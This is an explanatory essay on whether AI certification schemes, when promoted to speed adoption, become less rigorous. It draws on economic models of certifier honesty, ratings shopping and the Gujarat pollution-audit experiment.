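# Does certification lose rigour when it is sold as a way to speed AI adoption?

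## How certification works and why it is promoted as a way to spread AI

Certification is a third party's written statement that a product, system or organisation meets a stated standard. Familiar examples are the safety mark on a plug and the quality and security certificates that large customers ask companies for before signing a contract. Certifiers now also sell certificates for artificial intelligence. Governments and standards bodies recommend them, partly on the grounds that they will make people and firms more willing to use AI. A body that wants AI to be used more may be less strict about whether a given system should pass. Whether such bodies actually demand or check less is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on who checks whom and who pays.

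### The chain from standard to buyer

A standard is a document that lists requirements, and the organization that writes it often doesn't check whether companies meet them. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), for example, only develops standards, as its page *How to become a certification body* explains. Independent, mostly private certifiers check companies against those standards and issue certificates in their own names.

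A certification scheme sets rules that a standard leaves open, such as how many samples a certifier should test, how many days an audit should last and how often the auditor should come back. The scheme owner writes these rules and licenses the mark. The owner can be a public authority, a trade association or the certifier itself, according to ISO's draft guide to such schemes (ISO, 2025).

An accreditation body, usually a national one, checks that the certifier is competent and impartial. For ISO's management standards, this accreditation is optional. In Europe, the accreditation body must also evaluate the certification scheme itself. European Accreditation's *EA procedure and criteria for the evaluation of conformity assessment schemes* (2023) sets requirements for scheme owners and a mandatory procedure for evaluating their schemes.

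In AI, for example, ISO and its sister body IEC wrote ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI. Lagonsin (2026) reported in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation* that the accreditation body for Australia and New Zealand had approved an Australian certifier to audit organisations against the standard, one of only four certifiers the body had accredited for it. Firms apply to that certifier for certification and then show the certificate to their customers.

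Money moves through this chain in the opposite direction to authority. The buyer pays the applicant for the product, and the applicant pays the certifier. Under the British Compost Certification Scheme (2026), for example, a composter pays between £1,245 and £4,265 before tax for certification and audit, depending on tonnage. REAL, the company behind the scheme, recovers some of its costs for approving laboratories from the certifiers, and the composters' fees include this amount. Other scheme owners may charge for access to the scheme or for use of its mark.

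The certifier in turn pays the accreditor. *Accreditation costs*, a price guide from the United Kingdom's national accreditation body, UKAS, puts a small certifier's initial assessment at about £11,400 and each yearly follow-up at about £10,200. These amounts cover time, travel and a flat annual fee. India's accreditor, NABCB, also charges the firms that verify claims for the country's carbon-trading scheme a fee per certificate, which is 1,000 rupees each for up to a hundred and less at higher volumes (NABCB, 2025). This gives the accreditor some financial interest in how many certificates its clients issue. The buyer, for whose benefit the certificate exists, pays only the applicant.

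### Product certificates, management-system certificates and declarations

A product certificate covers the thing sold, such as compost that a certifier has tested against the British compost specification. How far it covers next year's output depends on the scheme. In the simplest type of scheme that ISO describes, the certifier examines a sample and the certificate does not cover later items. Fuller types add repeat tests on goods from the factory or shops, and visits to the production line.

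A management-system certificate covers an organisation's procedures. A hospital with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate has satisfied an auditor that it has a system for assigning responsibility for its AI, assessing the risks and correcting faults. The certificate does not show that the hospital's scan-reading software finds tumours.

When a maker declares that its own product meets a requirement, no outside body judges the claim. ISO's draft gives the example of a manufacturer that holds a certificate for its environmental management but itself declares that its product meets a requirement on recycled material. Certificates and declarations are both forms of "conformity assessment", the general name for any procedure that shows that something meets its requirements. An AI product can therefore undergo conformity assessment without anyone independent checking it.

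### The argument that certificates speed adoption

The argument for certification starts from the premise that buyers cannot judge AI products for themselves. A hospital choosing software to read scans cannot tell from a demonstration and a brochure how often the software will be wrong on its own patients. A press release for a new seal, AIQA Global's *Buyers Can't See How the AI in a Product Is Run* (2026), uses this premise as its headline. Buyers who cannot tell good software from bad will not pay extra for the good, and may put off buying altogether, so a careful maker earns nothing from its care. If only good products can obtain a certification mark, the hospital buys with more confidence, the careful maker sells more, and the careless maker has a reason to improve.

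Certification also saves labour. Without a certificate, two hundred hospitals considering the same product each carry out their own investigation, and most of these are shallow. One thorough check that all the hospitals trust could replace them. Accreditors extend this saving across borders under the principle "accredited once, accepted everywhere", which UKAS's *Celebrating the launch of Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated* restated when the accreditors' two world bodies merged in January 2026. IEEE's *From Compliance to Competitive Advantage*, a sales page from the engineers' association that owns the CertifAIEd scheme, offers applicants the same saving through shorter reviews by their customers.

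Governments and certifiers promote certification in similar terms. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) says that "assurance can increase confidence in AI systems, supporting AI adoption and economic growth". Assurance here means measuring, evaluating and communicating whether an AI system can be trusted, and certification is one form of it. The certifier BSI sells a certificate for AI agents, and its page *AIUC Agentic AI Certification* promises evidence "to support confidence and responsible adoption of agentic AI systems".

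The argument is a good one, and it also supports rigour, because a mark helps good products only as long as bad ones cannot get it. A scheme owner who wants AI to spread over decades should want a hard test. But every refusal or extra requirement may lose the scheme a user this year, while a false pass (a certificate given to something that does not meet the standard) may come to light much later or never. Buyers who cannot inspect a product can seldom check how well it was inspected. ISO acknowledges the trade-off in its advice on follow-up checks, where it says the balance between assurance and cost "can be a key element to whether a scheme is utilized or not".

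### Stringency, strictness and erosion

The rigour of a certification depends on its stringency, which is how much the written standard requires, and its strictness, which is how thoroughly and honestly the certifier checks compliance. The two can vary independently, since an auditor can be lax in applying a demanding standard or strict in applying a weak one. *The Institutional Design of Voluntary Environmental Programs*, which compares the rules of more than 400 such programmes, concludes that weak monitoring and enforcement let firms shirk even when the standard is demanding.

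A laboratory that re-tests certified goods against the standard can catch lax checking, because it will find products that should have failed. Re-testing won't show that the standard itself is too easy, since products that meet it have passed correctly.

*Do Private Regulations Ratchet Up?* (Judge-Lord, Cashore and McDermott, 2020) attributes long-running disputes over whether rival certification schemes "race to the bottom" to scholars using "stringency" to mean different things. It distinguishes the range of matters a standard covers, how prescriptive its rules are, and the level of performance it requires. The paper compares two competing American forestry schemes, one founded by environmental activists and their allies and the other by the industry's trade association. Both became more prescriptive over time, the activists' scheme more so. The activists' additions were also more likely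 to cost firms money, while many of the industry scheme's additions may even have benefited firms. More prescriptive rules are therefore poor evidence that a standard is harder to meet. The study covers only the written rules of competing schemes, so it doesn't show how honestly auditors applied them.

A weak certification programme may also have been weak from the start, rather than having lost rigour over time. The clearest example is 33/50, one of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) voluntary programmes examined in *Government Clubs* (Coglianese and Nash, 2008). The agency launched it in 1991 to halve national releases of seventeen toxic chemicals by 1995. It invited about 8,000 companies, and about 1,300 facilities joined. To join, a manager wrote a short letter promising to cut at least one of the chemicals by any amount, and the agency supplied a one-paragraph sample. Each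 member received a certificate of appreciation. The agency could not quantify the reductions promised by as many as 40 per cent of the companies, and it never checked whether individual companies had kept their promises.

This was recognition rather than proper certification, because nobody checked anything. It was not erosion either, because there was no earlier rigour to lose. Erosion means that a scheme demands less, or checks less well, than it once did. Showing it requires comparable measurements from at least two dates, so a single failure rate is not enough, however alarming. Even a before-and-after comparison can miss the effect of the adoption motive, because a scheme owner eager for users may set low requirements from the start, and the comparison would then show no decline.

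### Four pressures that look alike

Certification faces at least four pressures, though its critics tend to speak of a single conflict of interest. A remedy for one pressure may leave the others unchanged.

Applicants pay the certifier, so a certifier that refuses a certificate risks losing the client's fees. Guidance from ACCREDIA (2019), Italy's accreditation body, cites the clause of the international standard for certifiers that treats income from clients as a potential threat to impartiality. The guidance still allows a certifier to work for a single client, as long as the certifier addresses this threat in its risk analysis and the accreditor increases its surveillance.

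*Certifiers compete.* Being paid by applicants puts more pressure on a certifier when applicants can switch to a more lenient one. A sole certifier may depend on applicants' fees and still refuse an applicant without losing it to a rival. ISO's draft advises scheme owners to admit enough certifiers that applicants have reasonably similar choices and costs, which is sensible competition policy but also makes it easier for applicants to switch. In September 2025 UKAS had seven certifiers close to accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001 and twelve more working towards it.

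*The scheme owner has a promotional purpose*, meaning that its stated aim is to increase the use or sale of what it certifies. For example, a Cloud Security Alliance announcement describes AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, as "designed to unlock enterprise adoption". A government department could have the same aim without charging applicants.

Targets for speed or volume, such as fifty approvals by December, give certification staff a reason to hurry, whoever pays them and whatever the scheme is for.

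A private firm that owns a certification scheme, issues its certificates, competes with other firms and has sales goals faces several pressures at once. If its checks turn out to be poor, the scheme's promotional purpose is only one possible cause. To isolate the effect of that purpose, a study would have to vary it and keep everything else the same. For example, the same certifiers, paid the same fees and given no quotas, could check similar products under two schemes, one set up to encourage sales and the other only to keep out dangerous goods. If the scheme meant to encourage sales had more false passes or a lower written standard, that would suggest that the promotional purpose reduces rigour. A similar test would be possible if a scheme owner's mandate changed from protection to promotion while its fees, certifiers and targets stayed the same.

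The EPA programmes provide partial evidence on whether the drive to recruit members can itself weaken screening. The agency clearly wanted members, but it screened applicants itself, so there was no certifier paid by applicants and no rival certifier offering an easier route. Coglianese and Nash still found that recruiting and screening conflicted. They judged that such programmes can have high growth or high standards, but not both.

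The agency chose between the two based on what it offered participants. The 33/50 programme offered little beyond a certificate and asked for almost nothing. Project XL, announced in 1995, offered waivers from environmental rules, and the agency scrutinised each proposal closely, even though President Clinton had declared that it would complete fifty agreements within the first year. Reaching fifty took five years. An agreement needed 26 months on average, and in eleven early projects the process cost companies about $350,000 per proposal. Performance Track offered moderate rewards, set moderate entry requirements and had about 550 members. The study coded all 29 comparable EPA programmes that existed in 2004 and reports the same pattern, with larger rewards going together with tougher screening and fewer members.

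The proposed explanation is political risk. An agency that hands out real privileges will have to answer to Congress and the press if a favoured company turns out to be a polluter. On this account, wanting wide uptake leads to laxity only when the sponsor has little to lose from a bad member. The evidence is correlational and concerns entry requirements more than the accuracy of checks. Tougher entry requirements also did not ensure good performance. In 2007 the EPA's own Inspector General found that some Performance Track members did worse than their sector's average on compliance and toxic releases. A regulator watched by environmental groups is also in a different position from a private owner of an AI seal.

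### What different kinds of evidence can show

Economic models can identify the conditions under which a certifier paid by applicants would stay strict, but not how often those conditions hold. Experiments that change who chooses and pays the auditor can isolate the effect of payment. Statistical studies of real markets cover far more certificates and can compare degrees of competition, but the firms they compare also differ in other ways. Independent re-tests count false passes directly but do not reveal their cause, and they can show a decline in rigour only if someone repeats them. Inquiries after a failure can trace who knew what and who ignored it, but they cover only cases that came to light because something went wrong. Experiments on buyers test whether people notice a mark and can tell a strict one from a lax one, which determines whether a scheme would lose anything by being lax.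 The published rules of AI schemes and government programmes show how strict the written requirements are, and often who pays whom. Most of this evidence concerns payment by applicants, with much less on the promotional purpose.

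## Economic models of when a paid certifier stays strict

Economists usually model a certifier as a business funded by applicants' fees, so their models are mainly about the effects of payment by applicants. They are relevant to the goal of promoting adoption only indirectly, when the certifier cares how many customers it has or gives weight to the interests of the sellers it certifies.

### When a seal is informative

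Buyers learn something good from a seal only if trustworthy sellers are more likely to hold it than untrustworthy ones. Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, derived this condition from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write P(t) for the share of sellers who are trustworthy, P(s|t) for the share of trustworthy sellers who hold the seal, and P(s|not t) for the share of untrustworthy sellers who hold it. The chance that a sealed seller is trustworthy is then

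P(t|s) = P(s|t) P(t) ÷ [P(s|t) P(t) + P(s|not t) P(not t)]

The seal should raise a buyer's confidence if this exceeds P(t). Dividing both sides by P(t) and multiplying by the bracket gives P(s|t) > P(s|t) P(t) + P(s|not t) P(not t). Since P(t) and P(not t) add up to one, this reduces to

P(s|t) > P(s|not t)

The condition does not depend on the share of sellers in the market who are trustworthy.

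Suppose 800 of 1,000 sellers are trustworthy. A buyer who ignores seals and picks at random has an 80% chance of finding a trustworthy one. The table shows how three seals would change that chance.

| Trustworthy sellers with the seal | Untrustworthy sellers with the seal | Seals issued | Chance that a sealed seller is trustworthy | Chance that an unsealed seller is trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
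| 90% | 10% | 740 | 97% | 31% |
| 95% | 70% | 900 | 84% | 40% |
| 30% | 60% | 360 | 67% | 88% |

The seal that 70% of untrustworthy sellers hold is still slightly informative, and 160 more sellers hold it than hold the strict one. Buyers would do better to avoid sellers who hold the seal in the bottom row.

A certifier can produce that bottom row without favouring bad applicants, because the shares depend on who applies as well as on who passes. If 30% of trustworthy sellers and 60% of untrustworthy ones apply, a certifier that passes everybody will get exactly these figures. A certifier that rejects a quarter of its untrustworthy applicants will get the same figures if 80% of untrustworthy sellers apply. Economists call this tendency of untrustworthy sellers to apply more often adverse selection. A well-known firm may sell well without a seal, while a dubious one has more to gain from the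 certifier's reputation.

### What a certifier risks by passing a bad applicant

A certifier that passes a bad applicant gains something now and risks its reputation later. As a simple illustration, assume that it refuses the applicant only if

gain from passing the applicant < chance of exposure × value of its reputation

A certifier's reputation is worth the future profit it would lose if buyers stopped believing its certificates. Suppose that reputation is worth £1 million, and the certifier would gain £20,000 by passing an applicant that should fail, with a 5% chance of exposure. The expected loss is £50,000, so the certifier refuses. If a body that wants AI to spread adds a reward of £40,000 for every certificate, the gain rises to £60,000 and the certifier passes the applicant.

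This result assumes the reward is short-lived. If the reward continues for years, a certifier that loses its reputation loses the later rewards too. Once those later rewards are worth more than £200,000, the equivalent of five further certificates, the expected loss exceeds £60,000 and the certifier refuses again. A bonus for meeting a December target is therefore more dangerous than a standing subsidy of the same size, provided exposure would end the subsidy.

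Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2009), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, proved a formal version of the condition for credit rating agencies, which are paid by the companies whose bonds they rate. In their model, an agency that finds an investment to be bad reports this truthfully only if its fee for a good rating is less than e × p × ρ, where e is the probability that the agency's finding is correct, p is the probability that a bad investment defaults, and ρ is the value of the agency's future profits. The chance of exposure is e × p, because investors can catch the agency only when a default occurs. Bolton and his colleagues assume that investors can then tell a lie from an honest mistake, which they admit is "somewhat extreme". A default is a public event with a date, whereas poor management of an AI system may never come to light so clearly. In the model, a lower p makes lying more attractive.

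One might expect a lower fee to reduce the temptation. Strausz (2004), in *Honest Certification and the Threat of Capture*, found the opposite. In his model a new seller arrives in each period with a product whose quality, somewhere between 0 and 1, only the seller knows. The certifier can test the product at cost c and announce the true result for a price p, or it can sell a false top grade for a bribe. Selling the false grade is "capture". Buyers discover the true quality after purchase, and never again trust a certifier that lied. Rearranged, his condition for honesty is

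[δ ÷ (1 − δ)] × (1 − 2p)(p − c) ≥ λ(1 − p)

Future honest profits must be worth at least as much as one bribe. The left side represents those profits, where 1 − 2p is the share of sellers who pay for an honest certificate, p − c is the profit on each, and δ is the weight the certifier puts on next period's income relative to this period's. The right side is the most threatening bribe, 1 − p, multiplied by λ, the fraction of its value that reaches the certifier.

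If testing costs nothing and the certifier keeps the whole bribe, a monopolist charging its usual price of 0.25 earns an average of 0.125 a period from honest work and can take a bribe of 0.75. It stays honest only if it values its future business at six periods' profit or more. At a price of 0.10, the minimum rises to more than eleven periods' profit. If two certifiers split the customers at 0.25, the minimum for each is twelve. Strausz concluded that honest certification requires high prices and tends towards monopoly, and that the price that best protects honesty is somewhat above the ordinary monopoly price.

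An adoption drive therefore has mixed effects on honesty in this model. Cheap certificates and a wide choice of certifiers help a scheme spread, but they also leave each certifier with less to lose from dishonesty. More applicants per certifier has the opposite effect, because it puts more future business at stake. These results depend on the assumption that buyers learn the truth after purchase. Strausz acknowledged that imperfect detection would require a more complicated theory.

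A good reputation can lead a certifier to become lax. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) examines the rating agencies' defence that they would never risk their reputations. In its model, the defence holds only if a large enough fraction of an agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products. When complex products become a major source of income, the agency is sometimes too lax, and once its reputation is good enough it always inflates ratings. Bolton and colleagues describe the result as a cycle in which an agency builds trust through accuracy and later exploits it. A clean record therefore gives only limited reassurance. By the model's reasoning about other income, a firm that has long certified electrical goods risks more by issuing a false AI certificate than a start-up that certifies nothing else, as long as its electrical customers would hear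 of it.

One remedy is to make applicants pay in advance, whatever the result. Bolton and colleagues found that this makes agencies truthful in their model, and that banning shopping for ratings would improve the outcome further. They also warned that an agency paid regardless of the result has less reason to spend money on checking. Making buyers pay has drawbacks too. Stahl and Strausz (2012), in *Certification in Concentrated Markets*, argue that, all else being equal, society does better when the seller orders the test, because asking for one signals confidence in the product.

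### Why a certifier may prefer an easier test

Payment in advance removes the immediate reward for a false pass, but the certifier still wants applicants. *Two-sided reputation in certification markets* (Bouvard and Levy, 2013) models a certifier that receives the same fee whether the product passes or fails, so its profit depends only on how many sellers apply. Good sellers prefer an accurate certifier, but bad sellers apply only if their chance of passing justifies the fee. For example, if a fully trusted seal lets a seller charge 100 and certification costs 10, a bad seller will apply only if it has more than a 10% chance of passing, so a certifier known to catch more than 90% of bad products loses all the bad sellers' fees.

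The certifier in this model earns most when its reputation for accuracy is middling. If buyers think it careless, it works harder to attract good sellers, but if they think it very accurate, it may deliberately check less to encourage bad sellers to apply in future. The model has no bribes, and no fee depends on a pass. Since the result comes from wanting more applicants, it should also apply to a non-profit scheme owner that judges its success by how many firms sign up. This is one of the few results here that are relevant to the promotional purpose as well as to payment.

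Competition can make this certifier more or less accurate, depending on whether sellers can hold more than one certificate. If each seller can hold only one, competition rewards accuracy, because good sellers go to the more accurate certifier and bad sellers have to follow, since a seal that no good seller holds is worthless. If sellers can hold several, the certifiers share the same customers, and each has an incentive to be less accurate so that the combined checks do not deter bad sellers. An AI company can hold certificates under both ISO/IEC 42001 and AIUC-1.

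These results concern strictness. *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (Lizzeri, 1999) deals with something closer to stringency, which is how much a certifier chooses to reveal. It shows that in a class of markets a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality exceeds some minimal standard. Strausz's market, with free testing, gives a sense of why. If the certifier reveals exact quality, it charges 0.25 and half the sellers pay, so it earns 0.125 per seller. It could instead give every seller the same seal, which would reveal almost nothing about quality. If buyers assume that products without the seal are worthless, products with it sell for the average quality, 0.5, and every seller will pay almost that much for it. The certifier then earns nearly four times as much as it would by revealing exact quality.

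The certifier deceives nobody here, because buyers pay exactly what the average product is worth. A low standard can therefore be profitable from a scheme's first day, even when buyers are fully rational and the checks are honest. Lizzeri also found that competition can lead to full disclosure. Combined with Strausz's result, this means more competition may push certifiers to reveal more but also make it harder for them to stay honest.

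Asseyer and Weksler show in *Certification Design with Common Values* that a less precise test can leave the market better informed, because more sellers agree to take it. *Coarse Grades* makes a related argument for pass/fail marks, which can attract middling sellers who would avoid an exact score. Its example is the American Energy Star label, a voluntary mark that shows only that a product meets a standard for low energy use. By contrast, the EnergyGuide label can give actual consumption because makers of large appliances must use it. A scheme owner who wants to speed adoption could therefore have a good reason to relax a test, unless doing so mainly lets in products that buyers would have wanted to avoid.

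### Choosing between certifiers

Sellers who can pick their certifier can also hide unfavourable results. Economists call this ratings shopping, and it produces false passes even when every certifier is honest. Suppose each certifier mistakenly passes 10% of bad products, and their mistakes are independent. A seller with a bad product who tries one certifier has a 10% chance of a pass. If the seller tries two and shows buyers only the better result, the chance rises to 19%, and with three it rises to 27%.

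In Bolton and colleagues' model, a bond issuer sees the rating before deciding whether to buy and publish it, so it never buys a bad one. Sophisticated investors allow for this, but naive investors take ratings at face value and infer nothing from a missing one. Bolton and colleagues found that two agencies can leave investors worse off than one, even when the ratings are equally honest in both cases. A second agency supplies more information, but it also gives the issuer a second chance at a good rating to show naive investors.

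Farhi, Lerner and Tirole consider sellers who first apply to a strict certifier that keeps its refusals secret, then turn to a more lenient one if it rejects them. A buyer who understood this would read the lenient certifier's seal partly as a sign that a stricter one had refused the seller. They also analyse certifiers that sacrifice accuracy for speed, which resembles pressure from deadlines more than pressure from fees.

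*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) concludes that when users know each certifier's leanings, weak applicants will not always look for lax certifiers. In the model, the owner of a technology chooses a certifier, which learns the technology's hidden quality and endorses it or declines. Users then decide whether to adopt the technology. A tougher certifier is less likely to endorse it, but its endorsement persuades more users. The owner therefore wants the friendliest certifier that users will still believe.

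Suppose that hidden quality is equally likely to lie anywhere between −10 and 10, and that users adopt a technology if its known appeal plus its expected hidden quality is at least zero. A fairly attractive technology, with a known appeal of −2, needs an endorsement that implies an average hidden quality of 2. A certifier that endorses everything with hidden quality above −6 meets this need and passes 80% of candidates. An unattractive technology, with a known appeal of −8, needs an endorsement that implies an average of 8. Its owner needs a certifier that endorses only technologies with hidden quality above 6, which passes 20% of candidates. The owner of the less attractive technology therefore chooses the stricter certifier, because a more lenient certifier's endorsement would not persuade users to adopt it.

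*The Rules of Standard Setting Organizations* (Chiao, Lerner and Tirole, 2006) tested the model's predictions on nearly 60 bodies that set technical standards, mainly in computing and telecommunications. The model also predicts that owners of weak technologies must offer users more concessions, such as free use of patents. As predicted, bodies that favoured technology owners demanded fewer concessions. These bodies were also more common in mature fields, where the authors expected technologies to be more attractive. The link between favouring owners and demanding fewer concessions was weaker in fields with few bodies to choose from. However, maturity is a rough proxy for attractiveness, and the sample contained only bodies that had survived. The bodies also endorse technologies for knowledgeable engineering firms, which are unusually well placed to judge which bodies' endorsements to trust.

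### Buyers who learn slowly

Edelman offers two reasons why a certification scheme may survive with a worthless seal, even though one would expect buyers to notice and sellers to stop paying. Some buyers may be naive and trust the seal indefinitely, which keeps the scheme profitable if there are many of them and certification is cheap. Others may learn slowly and judge today's seal by the sellers who held it in earlier periods, so bad sellers who join later benefit from the reputation of the good early members.

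Suppose 80% of sellers in a market are trustworthy, and a certification scheme starts with 100 members, of whom 98 are trustworthy. It admits 50 more in the second year, of whom 40 are trustworthy, and another 100 in the third, of whom 50 are. The trustworthy share of members falls from 98% to 92% and then to 75%. In the third year, buyers who rely on the previous year's figure still believe it is 92%, although a certified seller is now less likely to be trustworthy than a seller picked at random from the market. An untrustworthy seller who joins in the second or third year profits from the seal until buyers revise their estimate.

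A certifier whose first members were crooks could not easily gain a reputation to exploit. Edelman therefore predicts that a seal's membership will start out good and get worse, and his data on TRUSTe, a privacy seal for websites, broadly fit this pattern. However, the quality of members can fall even if the certifier has not become less strict. A test that was always easy will admit few bad sellers while only reputable firms apply, but many once other firms notice how easy it is.

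### When wanting adoption favours rigour

Most of these models mix payment with promotion, so it helps to remove payment. In the example of the 1,000 sellers, suppose the scheme owner takes no fees and wants as many sealed sellers as possible to find customers. Buyers will deal with a sealed seller only if they think the seller is at least 90% likely to be trustworthy. The strict test gives 740 sellers a seal that is right 97% of the time, and the lax test gives 900 sellers a seal that is right 84% of the time.

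If buyers can see which test the scheme uses, the strict test brings customers to 740 sellers and the lax test to none. If buyers cannot see this and assume that any seal is 97% reliable, the lax test brings customers to 900 sellers. A scheme owner that wants adoption will therefore choose the strict test in the first case and the lax test in the second, even though nobody has paid it. If buyers learn slowly which test is used, the lax test brings customers to more sellers at first, but to fewer once buyers catch up. A scheme owner that has to report its uptake within a year will care mostly about the first stage.

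Lerner and Tirole's model comes closest to representing a promotional purpose directly, because its certifier may weigh the technology owner's profit as well as users' benefit. The more weight the certifier gives to profit, the lower its threshold for endorsement. Users who are aware of this weighting discount the endorsement, and beyond some point they ignore it. Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2005) found in *Certifying New Technologies* that, in the simplest setting, a standards body certifies effectively only if it puts enough weight on users' interests. A promotional scheme would then defeat itself, but only if users noticed its leanings.

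A certifier with a public mission can also have reason to be lax. *Honest versus Misleading Certification* models a certifier of environmental quality that cares about both revenue and social welfare. Its incentive to mislead grows with the weight it puts on revenue. But more adoption increases welfare only if the adopted products are good. A ministry that measures public benefit by uptake could therefore prefer a lax test even if it put no weight on revenue.

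Even well-informed buyers may have no reason to reward strictness if they need the certificate for an official purpose. Cole and Cooley, in *Credit ratings and regulatory risk weights*, argue that the main problem with credit ratings was the government's use of them in regulation, rather than who paid for them. If a regulation or a tender accepts any accredited AI certificate, a buyer who knows that a certifier is lenient may still be content with its certificate, because it satisfies the rule as well as a stricter one would.

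## Experiments on auditors chosen and paid by the audited firm

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. Four economists changed that arrangement at some factories but not others, and checked both sets of reports against independent measurements. Psychologists have studied, on a smaller scale, whether auditors unintentionally favour their clients. This research concerns selection and payment by the audited firm. The Gujarat audits do not test the effect of a promotional purpose, because they were compulsory and nobody used them to promote anything.

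### Pollution audits in Gujarat before the reform

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat made factories with high pollution potential submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons to measure pollutants in the waste water and the boiler chimney. The audit firm then reported to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. A bad report could be expensive for the factory, because the regulator could close it or cut off its water and electricity.

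*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) lists the safeguards already in force. Every four-person audit team had to meet technical requirements and renew its certification with the regulator every two years. A team could audit at most 15 factories a year, and an audit firm could not work for the same factory for more than three years in a row. An auditor caught filing inaccurate reports risked losing its certification and having its reports for other factories declared void. The three-year limit went further than American law. Three former heads of the US securities regulator supported compulsory rotation of company auditors when Congress reformed auditing in 2002, but Congress did not adopt it.

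The rules let the factory and the auditor agree on the price. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), and people in the trade said a report could be bought for 10,000 to 15,000. At a textile plant, the most common type in the study, taking all the required samples and having a laboratory analyse them cost around 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably not taking all the samples. The regulator thought the reports were useless for enforcement and barely reviewed them. Factory owners sued to have the audits abolished, arguing that the regulator was not following up on them, but lost.

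### The four changes

The regulator asked researchers for help in 2009, according to *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*, a summary by J-PAL, the network of economists that ran the trial. The trial covered 473 factories in and around Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. A lottery assigned 233 of them to a new system for two years and left 240 under the old one.

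Under the new system the researchers picked each factory's auditor at random, and the factory had to accept the choice. They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees out of a central pool, enough to cover the tests and leave a modest profit. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically about ten days later, using the same methods at the same pipe or chimney. Auditors knew that this could happen but not where or when.

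In the second year the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, scoring each auditor on the difference between its readings and the repeat readings. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges repeated readings at a sample of factories under the old system too. The researchers did not warn the auditors there, pass the results to the regulator or use them to set anyone's pay. For both systems, they now had auditors' reported readings and an independent team's measurements taken at almost the same time.

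### How far the reports were from the truth

The table compares the auditors' readings with the repeat readings. The first row covers all the pollutants analysed, and its figures for the new system are calculated from the study's regression estimates. The second row covers particulate matter (soot and dust from the boiler chimney) and gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit.

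| | Old system: auditors | Old system: repeat readings | New system: auditors | New system: repeat readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, all pollutants | 84.5% | 55.7% | 66.9% | 61.5% |
| Just under the limit, particulate matter | 73% | 19% | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that 84.5% of readings were within the limit, when the true share was 55.7%. The study's best-known finding, that 29% of audits falsely reported compliance, comes from this gap of 28.8 percentage points. The 29% is a share of individual readings, each for a single pollutant. A factory's report contains several readings, so the figure is not the share of factories that wrongly passed.

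Auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the particulate limit, while repeat readings put 59% over it. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' figures fell just below the limit, compared with only 19% of the repeat readings, which rules out the possibility that factories were aiming for that range to save money on filters. The repeat readings also included more very clean results than the auditors had reported. Auditors who measured honestly and lowered only the bad results would have had no reason to leave these out. Duflo and colleagues suggest that writing down a figure just under the limit was cheaper than taking a proper sample.

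The new system cut the gap from 28.8 points to 5.4, a fall of 81%. About 30% of factories in each group filed no report in a given year, which could distort the comparison if the factories that didn't file differed between the groups. Adjusting for recorded differences between factories that did and did not file lowers the estimated improvement from 23 points to 19. Auditors under the new system still reported some false readings, placing 39% of particulate readings just under the limit when the true share was 14%.

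Duflo and colleagues also report that auditors under the new system gave pollution readings "50% to 70% higher". These percentages are the share of the understatement that the reform removed, not the increase in the concentrations that auditors wrote down. They measured each pollutant in standard deviations, a unit based on how much readings vary from factory to factory, so that they could average soot with sulphur dioxide and waste water. Auditors under the old system understated pollution by 0.30 standard deviations on average. The new system raised their readings, relative to the repeat readings, by 0.15 to 0.21 standard deviations, which is 50% to 70% of 0.30.

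A standard deviation here is a large amount of pollution. For biochemical oxygen demand, a common measure of water pollution, it was 203 milligrams per litre at factories whose waste water received no further treatment, and the legal limit was 30. An understatement of 0.30 standard deviations would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the limit.

### What the factories did

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution in both groups again. Pollution was on average 0.21 standard deviations lower at factories under the new system. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* reports this as a 28% fall. Nearly all of the fall was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

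A few extremely dirty factories under the old system account for part of this difference. Capping the top 1% of readings shrinks it to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues defend the uncapped figure because those factories had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could also be due to chance. The worst polluters apparently polluted less but still exceeded the limit.

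This is because the regulator mostly kept its toughest responses for extreme violations. When its own inspectors found a reading less than one and a half times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in fewer than 10% of cases. For readings above ten times the limit, it did so in more than 70% of cases. Factories with moderate violations therefore had little reason to change, even if an audit reported them honestly.

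### Which change made the difference

Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same season, nine in the first year and 15 in the second. The same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a factory under the new system than at one under the old. The firms were evidently able to measure pollution properly, and did so where the terms of the job rewarded it. The comparison rules out other explanations. If the reform had merely attracted more honest firms, each firm would have reported the same way under both systems. If extra income or being watched by researchers had made the firms more careful, their reports should have improved at all their factories.

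Duflo and colleagues found weaker evidence when they compared each firm with itself and subtracted the repeat readings. The improvement was 0.15 standard deviations, and a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 12% of the time. The much larger set of audit reports, without that subtraction, gives a clear result.

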